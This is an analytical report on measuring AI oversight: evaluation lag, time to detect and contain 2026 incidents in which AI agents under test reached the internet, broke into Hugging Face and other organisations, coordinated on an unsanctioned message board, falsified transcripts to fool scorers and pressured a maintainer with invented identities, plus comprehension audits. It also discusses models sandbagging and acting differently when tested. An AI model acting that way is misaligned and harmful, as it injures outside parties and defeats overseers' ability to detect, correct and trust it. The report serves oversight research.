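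Unreleased models have no launch date, so their evaluation lag can be counted from the end of training instead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that METR learned about during its 11 weeks of work on the company, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR published its report on 5 November, so even if it counts as an evaluation of Model 2, it came three to four months after that model's training ended. However, the report was about the speed of research, and the 20 November measurements cover only public models.

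These models came so close together that if evaluators had taken two months over Model 2, as they did with GPT-5.2, Anthropic would have finished training at least one successor by the time the result came out. Rodriguez warns in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each such round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next.

### Evaluation lag as a threshold

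Suppose a regulator required an adequate evaluation within 14 days of a model's first consequential use, and suspended internal use if the company missed the deadline. Counting the days is easy, but the company and the regulator would first have to agree on when consequential use began and what counts as an adequate evaluation.

An evaluation must be precise enough to settle the decision it informs. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. A company that had promised stricter security above three hours would know that it had to act, but one that had chosen 20 hours would not know whether it had to. A regulator could therefore reject any evaluation whose interval includes the threshold for action, which would give developers a reason to pay for longer tasks. Developers could fairly object that this rule might halt their work merely because nobody has built a suitable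 test. It would be more practical to treat an inconclusive result as if the model had crossed the threshold, so that work could continue under the stricter conditions.

A company can manipulate the start date by describing months of useful work as "internal testing". One way to prevent this is to count from the date a model first receives permission to change code or data that the company depends on. An auditor could check that date in the access logs.

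A 14-day deadline would also leave almost no slack, since METR says a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Alternatively, companies could keep the model out of consequential use until the evaluation is finished, which would reduce the lag to zero. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a two-week hold would take up about a fifth of the interval. For models that finish training a month or two apart, it would take up between a quarter and a half. Companies in a race would push hard to shorten the hold.

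They could do so without making the test runs any faster. In theory, METR's main set of about 1,000 runs needs only a day. The rest of the time is spent setting up access, finding the tools and settings that work best for the model, repairing broken tasks, and having several people check suspicious runs for cheating. An evaluator who skipped the search for good settings would probably underestimate the model. Skipping the check for cheating might have led to a report of 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when 11.3 was the better estimate. Either shortcut would cut the lag from two weeks to a few days and make the company appear to have improved its oversight. A rule on lag therefore also has to specify the evaluation procedure, including how many runs people must inspect.

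Even a careful, timely evaluation may mislead if the model recognises it as a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems typically know when they are being tested, and that they behave better when they know. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent will misuse a password it finds, because a clean result may show only how the model acts when it expects scrutiny. A capable model might also hold back on a test of ability, which would make its time horizon look shorter than it is. METR has been improving the automated monitors it uses to catch deliberate underperformance.

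METR is considering several remedies. Highly realistic simulations might keep a model from noticing the test, though METR is unsure whether anyone can build them. Researchers could also examine a model's internal activity or written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Or companies could track what their models do in real work, where there is no test to recognise. But that evidence exists only once the model is in use, so an evaluation that depends on it will always lag somewhat. A regulator could ask for a standard evaluation before consequential use and a second one, based on records of real work, a month or two later.

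## Time to detection and time to audit in the incidents of 2026

An evaluation can be finished on time and still miss dangerous behaviour. Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI took unauthorised actions against outside people and organisations. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When prevention fails, the damage depends on how soon people notice and how fast they can stop the agents. The published accounts contain enough dates to measure both, as well as how long it took to explain what had happened.

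### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it on 8 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

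Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a detection system that uses a language model to sort real warnings from routine noise. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models that other developers download. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

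OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to look into the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two while responding to the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. Nine days had passed since the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and it might have taken longer if Hugging Face had not investigated too.

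The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. One agent also solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

It is harder to say when containment was complete. OpenAI had shut down the work involving the research model's family by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Containment took five and a half hours, four days, six days or ten days, depending on which step counts as its completion.

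### Warnings that came earlier

Counting from 11 July leaves out several earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led them to discover that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline the same day and restarted the tests on 7 July with new restrictions, but the agents were back on the internet a day later.

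Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that the research agents had been trained while the earlier message board and unintended internet access existed. Responders acted promptly when the service failed in early July, but they did not understand how the events were connected. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

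Time to detection therefore depends on who has to know about the problem and how much they have to understand. If detection means that any employee noticed agents behaving oddly, OpenAI detected the problem weeks before the attack. If it means that someone with the authority to stop the tests understood that agents were working together against outside systems, OpenAI detected it on 20 July. A company could report either date in good faith. The second is more useful because an observation that never reaches a decision-maker does not help anyone intervene.

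### Intervals in four cases

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The first case dated from April. Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved in the incidents, four of them affecting the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to The State of AI, two of the three organisations had not noticed the access.

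AISI discovered a similar problem two days before Anthropic's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and all runs had ended within an hour of the alert.

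A fourth case concerns OpenAI agents' access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. According to the dates given, which remain unverified, the agents accessed the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September.

| Case | Who detected it | Action to detection | Detection to containment | Detection to published account |
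|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, at Hugging Face | The victim, with AI-assisted monitoring | About 2 days | Exact time unknown; access cut on 13 July | About 3 days |
| Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI | OpenAI, after an alert about its own systems and contact with the victim | 9 days | Victim had already ended the attack; OpenAI's shutdowns continued until 29 July | 1 day for a first notice, 37 days for full reports |
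| Medicare portal access | Unknown | 44–74 days (unverified) | Unknown | Unknown; 10–40 days until the government was told (unverified) |
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months for the earliest | Unknown | 7 days at most |
| AISI's test runs | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | Within 1 hour | 7 days |

The public heard about most of these incidents fairly soon after the developer did, and the long delays came before detection. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within a week of discovery would have changed little in Anthropic's case, because the April breach had gone unnoticed for about three months.

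In the three confirmed cases, nobody caught the first unauthorised action by monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI says its alert came from general security monitoring after the fact, and that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Anthropic had the transcripts but did not search them for this kind of breach until another company's disclosure prompted it to. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught these breaches.

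### What the Hugging Face audit required

Explaining the attack took longer than stopping it. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI, talked to nine of its researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

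They could not have read everything themselves. Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, the transcripts contained about 2 billion words. Three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need more than 20 years. The average is an assumption, but even at a tenth of that length, the reading would have taken about two years.

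Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of uneven quality. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a deceptive code submission to Hugging Face without making clear it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

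Wijk and colleagues nevertheless say that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. But commercial AI services refused to process the attack data, because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. Both cases are good evidence that AI can greatly speed up an audit, but weaker evidence that it can do one alone, since human investigators had to catch the errors in Wijk and colleagues' study and expect that some remain.

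An audit also depends on accurate records. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The cases the investigators found were small experiments in which the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. The finding is still more worrying than METR's earlier list of incidents, in which no agent had effectively erased evidence from its logs.

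Time to audit was 46 days, from the attack on 11 July to the publication of the independent report on 26 August. The investigators began on 29 July, 18 days after the attack. They made three visits over the next 18 days, and the report was published ten days after the last one. They worked on site for only six of the 46 days, so faster AI analysis alone would not have shortened the process much. Signing an access agreement before an incident might save more time. Collecting complete data at the outset might also help, since the second and third visits were partly needed to deal with gaps in what OpenAI had first provided.

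The audit was also narrower than the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal scope went back to 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from that week in July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, calls these terms extremely restrictive and asks for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. OpenAI did invite the team back twice and supply more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted.

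OpenAI's own report supplies some of the missing information, but the two accounts disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions to their exercises online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For those questions, the 46 days are only a lower limit on the time to an independent audit.

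### When control has failed

These incidents suggest a practical criterion: control over an AI system has failed when the responsible people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an action within the time available. For an action that nobody prevents, this means

> time to detection + time to containment > time available

The time available runs from the action until it causes harm. Unlike monitoring coverage, this criterion accounts for whether anyone responds. A company could monitor every action and have a load ratio well below 1, yet still fail if a warning arrives on Saturday and nobody reads it until Monday.

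Hugging Face may have had a problem of that kind. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The agents gained wide access in less than 13 hours, and their last recorded action came about 46 hours after their first command. Anyone applying the criterion has to name the harm first, because whether a company acted in time depends on it. Hugging Face was too late to prevent wide access, and OpenAI, which took nine days to learn of the attack, was much too late. But if the harm to avoid was tampering with public models, Hugging Face acted in time, because it found no evidence of tampering.

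The criterion also requires deciding who is responsible. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, but by then its agents had been contacting real people and organisations for up to three days. The open-source maintainer, who was not part of AISI, prevented the worst outcome by rejecting the code, so that rejection is weak evidence that AISI had control. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

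On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were misusing an internal service and had the power to stop the run, but judged that they did not need to. In the terms of *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the company had some oversight capacity that it did not turn into oversight achieved. Because the criterion says "cannot", it would not, taken literally, count this as lost control. Replacing "cannot" with "do not" would include this case, but also every case in which people knowingly accept a small risk. A workable compromise is to record such cases separately, with the reasons for the decision, so that an auditor can judge whether those reasons were sound.

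Some actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, happen too quickly for a person to step in. Only a monitor that can block them in advance, such as Anthropic's online monitor, can prevent the harm. OpenAI's coding product has an automated reviewer that checks risky actions, but the reviewer was not running in the ExploitGym tests. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each test run examined. This supports automated oversight, though the attack was already known and OpenAI chose the runs itself.

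### How far the evidence goes

Only detected incidents have a measurable time to detection. On 20 July, the longest delay in the three confirmed cases was nine days. Ten days later, the longest known delay was about three months, because an Anthropic breach from April had come to light. Recent months will always look better than they were, because the incidents that take longest to find are still undiscovered. A company that improved its searches might find several old breaches and report a worse average, while a company that never searched would have no delays to report.

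Staged incidents, such as the planted faults suggested earlier, avoid this problem because the organisers can also count the ones nobody finds. If a company staged 20 unauthorised actions and its staff noticed 12 within a day, it could report that they detected 60% within a day, without guessing how long the other eight would have taken. Searching old records also helps. AISI is auditing its past evaluations, and Anthropic has urged other laboratories to do the same. Each finding should include the date of the action, so that readers can tell an old failure from a new one.

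There are also too few cases to show a trend. Detection took between a few days and about three months in the three confirmed cases, which are not independent. Anthropic's search followed OpenAI's disclosure, and Mythos 5 was involved in both Anthropic's and AISI's incidents. AISI was faster than Anthropic, but this doesn't show that detection improved between April and late July. The two organisations had different monitoring, and AISI's agent happened to cause an unusual flow of data that a general security tool could recognise.

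Test conditions make the frequency of such incidents even harder to judge. Anthropic found problems in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500, and AISI in ten of 122, or about one in 12. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, while Anthropic's models got it through a configuration mistake. Both had switched off safeguards to see what the models could do. Many of OpenAI's exercises appear to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

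Ordinary use should therefore produce far fewer attacks per run, but people would not necessarily notice them sooner. A customer waiting for an agent to finish a job may spot something odd within minutes, but most customers have no security team and are not expecting an attack. The laboratories kept detailed records, employed specialists and were running hacking exercises at the time, yet two of them still took days or months to notice the attacks. However, their test systems lacked some of the automated checks that protect customers.

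The conditions were also closer to everyday work inside a laboratory than the word "test" suggests. OpenAI says that research work often runs without the safeguards it applies to its products. AISI warns that harm may come from capable agents with privileged access in internal research, as well as from people who misuse public models. AISI's directors told Burnham that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release. If so, staff may be relying on agents in settings where detection was slowest.

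## Testing whether people understand the work they approve

OpenAI's responders did not understand how the warnings before the attack were connected, so a faster alert would not have helped them. Some researchers therefore want to base the threshold on what supervisors understand, rather than on how much they review or how quickly they respond.

Some staff at AI labs say they are losing track of their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but that staff now have to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced. These remarks do not show how common the problem is, which is one reason to test for it.

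### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the minimum understanding of a task that a person must retain, in a given role and with AI help, for oversight to remain meaningful. Someone above the threshold can find faults in an output that looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop or call in someone else. Strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another, so a doctor who can reconstruct a diagnosis but does not notice that the evidence is too thin to act on falls below the threshold.

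Below it, approval becomes what Lin and colleagues call "empty oversight". The supervisor still signs off on the work and takes the blame if it goes wrong, but cannot tell whether it should go ahead. Nobody notices on ordinary days, because the AI system makes up for what the supervisor doesn't know. The supervisor's lack of understanding becomes apparent when something unusual happens and a person has to work out which assumption failed.

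People can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A developer may forget a programming language's syntax, but must know what has to stay true while the program runs, how it can fail and why it was designed that way. The threshold is also separate from how much people trust AI, so even a sceptical reviewer can fall below it after years without practice.

To find out who is above the threshold, Lin and colleagues suggest periodic checks without AI help. A developer might diagnose a bug that the examiner has planted, or trace the causes of a past incident. A doctor might review patient charts that contain deliberate errors. If people fail, the organisation can give them practice, redesign the tool, narrow their role or pass the responsibility to a team that understands the work.

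A regulator could not apply the proposal as it stands, because it has no pass mark, time limit or schedule and leaves each field to decide what its supervisors need to know. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) gives a reason for that flexibility: adequate understanding depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why. The engineer who wrote a training program and the manager who approves the finished model probably need different tests.

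Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses abruptly instead of declining steadily, but report no measurements to support this. The claim matters for choosing a pass mark. If reviewers catch 80% of planted faults when their understanding is above a certain level and 20% when it is below, that level is an obvious threshold. If the share they catch falls by one percentage point a month, there is no obvious threshold, and someone has to decide how many missed faults are acceptable.

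Repeated tests could show which pattern is right. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper that proposes a similar "surrender threshold", recommends tracking how well people perform without AI, so that they and their employers can see a decline coming.

### Evidence that relying on AI weakens supervisors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because operators' skills deteriorate. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, applies the argument to office work. It asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts loses the ability to sense what a contract leaves out, and recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots have to fly without autopilot.

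In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a related question with randomised experiments. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the main trial involved 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other worked by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

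The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The widest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer needs to recognise faulty code and explain why it fails.

The average hides large differences between people in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

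| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to debug or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
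| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. This suggests that AI need not reduce understanding if people use it to learn. But the groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the better ones may have asked better questions.

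The trial also tested whether people learned something new, not whether experts lost what they already knew. Its quiz came minutes after the task, so it provides little evidence about the slow decline that worries Bainbridge and Lin and colleagues. The trial does show that people who have just produced working code with AI may be unable to explain it, which is a problem if they also approve it.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those who used AI did better on a later test without it, and kept part of that advantage a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) describes a note-taking experiment by Chen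 and colleagues in which a highly automated tool reduced later comprehension, while moderate help kept people more engaged.

These results are compatible if understanding depends on which part of the work AI takes over. In the essay experiment, students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. In the coding trial, people could skip the reasoning that the quiz tested. A company therefore cannot infer how well its staff understand their work from how much they use AI.

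A test of understanding also needs a carefully chosen comparison. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored far higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it, but could not attribute the gap to AI, because exams also differ in format, stakes and timing. An employer who compared everyday work with an unaided test would face the same problem. Comparing each person's unaided results from one year to the next would be more informative.

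Even people who retain their skills may not use them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. A general exam would miss this, because an expert with approval fatigue could still pass it. An examiner would have to ask about something the expert had approved.

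### How a comprehension audit works

Comprehension audits test whether people understand the work they approve. In their October paper, Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of unaided checks into a procedure for AI laboratories, which would pause releases if people failed the checks.

Auditors first select a *contribution*, a meaningful piece of research or engineering for which a person or team is accountable. It could be an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how the company trains its models, and may involve many pull requests or hundreds of agents running at once. The auditors choose some contributions because they are important or show signs of weak review, and others at random. They study the code, plans and results before telling the team. They may then decide that a meeting is unnecessary, unless the contribution was chosen at random.

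The team then gets short notice of an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. Its members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and what changed as they worked. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or generate answers. They must also point out anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the audit measures what they understood when they approved it.

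How much the team needs to know depends on the subject. Auditors expect *deep understanding* of the design, the software's behaviour and the process the team followed. They expect *familiarity* with the main findings and the analysis of results. They expect only *limited* understanding of a model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, since nobody in the field can fully explain them. No one person needs to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

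The three grades are pass, conditional pass and fail. A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding throughout. A conditional pass sets a deadline for filling a gap in the team's understanding of a less important part, or a gap left by a departing colleague. A team fails if it has a significant gap in its understanding of an important part. The company must then pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution. The pause lasts until the team shows auditors that it has closed the gap, and it stays in force during an appeal. If the meeting does not take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything and be required to withdraw earlier releases.

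The paper illustrates the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built a tool that tries many training settings, scores the resulting models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, every pull request had a review, and all the automatic tests passed. The team leader explains the design well and says the tool excludes any run that ends early. When the auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run could therefore win partly on scores for tests it never took. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

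In the other case, an engineer notices a six-point swing in a test result, reruns the test and reports the second result. She does not know what caused the swing, cannot justify discarding the first run and forgot to enter the problem in the bug tracker. Her team passes because she can say what happened and what remains unexplained. Bodkin and colleagues treat her mistake as poor scientific judgement, which they say auditors should address with recommendations. This keeps the grade focused on understanding, but a pass therefore does not certify good oversight, which also requires people to act sensibly on what they understand.

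### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample, so they need to know how large it should be. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. If auditors pick one at random, it passes with probability 1 − f. If they pick *n* independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one failure is

> d = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of audits needed for a desired chance of detection, d:

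> n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f)

Suppose a quarter of all contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one. The number of audits they need is n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.01. Sixteen audits would give a chance of 98.998%, just short of the target, so Bodkin and colleagues round up to 17. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last applies the same formula to a failure rate of 1%.

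| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

At low failure rates, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of audits needed. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding a widespread loss of understanding than a rare one. If one project in a hundred has a team that does not understand it, 17 random audits will probably miss it, even if that project is the company's most dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to find such cases by looking for warning signs, such as a sharp drop in review comments.

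A small sample of audits gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If all 17 audits end in a pass, the auditors can be 99% confident only that the rate is below about 24%. A single failure does not prove a general decline either, since a laboratory with a failure rate of 5% would still have a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. One failure justifies fixing the contribution that failed, but it is a weak reason to restrict the whole company.

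The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every gap in understanding. If they recognise only 60%, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17 for the same 99% chance. Nobody knows what percentage they actually recognise. When the paper appeared, its authors had not yet tried the method at a laboratory, and they list the lack of real-world experience as a limitation.

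The proposed pilot would run at least 22 audits over about three months, with two full-time external auditors and no binding pauses. One criterion for success is that the two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of their ratings. This may be too easy to meet if failures are rare. Two auditors who each marked a random 5% of answers as inadequate, without listening to any of them, would agree about 90% of the time.

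Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, either staff understood their work or the audits had missed the gaps, and the pilot could not show which. The organisers could test the audits with stand-ins, giving a few engineers from other teams a day to study a contribution with AI help and then sending them to the examination as if they had built it. If the auditors could not tell the stand-ins from the real team, a pass would be weak evidence of understanding.

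### Cheating, independence, cost and blame

The stand-ins would also show how well cramming works. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unscripted follow-up questions to counter it, and the team in their first example failed at the second such question. Auditors also look for documents showing that people understood the work when they approved it. But an AI system can write convincing design notes in minutes, so these documents are weak evidence if people could have added them later.

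Cramming can help, since a team that studies its own code before an audit may find the fault itself. The paper cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues hope the prospect of an audit will have the same effect. But if a company completes 1,000 contributions a quarter and auditors examine 17, a given contribution has less than a 2% chance of being examined, unless it attracts the auditors' attention.

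Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a review board oversee the auditors, and they consider it a strong safeguard to make audits mandatory and have someone other than the laboratory choose the auditor. They concede that few organisations are qualified, that few laboratories exist to hire them, and that most access is voluntary, which leaves the auditors' independence in doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

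Running the pilot would take a modest amount of work for a large laboratory. It would need about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting preparation such as training the auditors and arranging access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. At the same rate, the 459 audits in the last row of the table would need about 21,000 auditor hours, or a year's work for 11 people with rare skills. Delaying a release after a failed audit would be a greater burden, but the pilot would not measure it because its failures would not delay any release.

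Critics may also fear that audits will make engineers scapegoats for systems that nobody could understand at the pace management demanded. The proposal makes understanding a collective duty, forbids punishing individuals for a failed audit, and makes a senior manager responsible for fixing the problem. These rules would help, but colleagues will still know whose answers delayed a launch. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that if a job's design makes understanding impossible, responsibility should move to the people who designed it.

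### Whether reliable automated checks make understanding unnecessary

A more basic objection is that people may not need to understand AI-written work if automated checks are good enough. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted software engineering, suggests that developers' expertise may shift from inspecting code towards judging the overall design and deciding when to step in. It also argues that companies must expand validation as AI raises output.

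Lin and colleagues reply that better AI does not remove the need for understanding, because people get less practice at handling failures when failures are rare. Bodkin and colleagues add that nobody has proved that automated control is adequate. They would require human understanding until a developer can present a strong *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

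Neither reply shows that understanding prevents more harm than automation would. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 95% of planted faults, while engineers who pass a comprehension audit catch 60%. A company that could afford only one would be safer with the AI reviewer, even though its staff understood less. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring results directly, including whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether they recover from the failure. A supervisor with good tools who can't explain every design choice might do better on such a test than an engineer who explains them eloquently. But the results would cover only the kinds of failure that someone had thought to stage.

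Someone also has to judge whether the 95% figure is believable, which requires understanding how the AI reviewer works and how the company tested it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AI control systems are also software that people need to understand. This suggests that auditors should start with the monitors, the automated reviewers and the tools that approve releases. There are far fewer of these than ordinary contributions, so auditors could examine all of them rather than a sample. People would then have better reason to delegate more of the remaining review.

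Data on escaped defects could help show whether ordinary contributions need the same treatment. If contributions that fail an audit have no more escaped defects than those that pass, the case for requiring understanding before release would be much weaker. The pilot is too small to settle this, since 22 audits at a failure rate of 10% would produce only about two failures. Laboratories would have to pool several hundred audits and follow the work for months.

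## The test of doubled research pace and METR's outside assessments

Comprehension audits are still a proposal, but Anthropic already assesses whether AI has doubled the pace at which its models improve. This test does not measure oversight directly, but faster progress increases the need for oversight. In 2026, METR examined Anthropic's answer, first using the company's reports and later its internal data.

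### The doubling criterion

Anthropic has used this criterion in *system cards*, the safety documents it publishes with new models. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, it gave the criterion as "a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress" and judged that AI's effect on its research was still "well short" of that. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, quotes the passage in a July note. *Sustained* means one good month is not enough. *AI-attributable* excludes gains from more computing power or from people's own ideas. *Overall pace* means faster coding counts only to the extent that it brings better models sooner.

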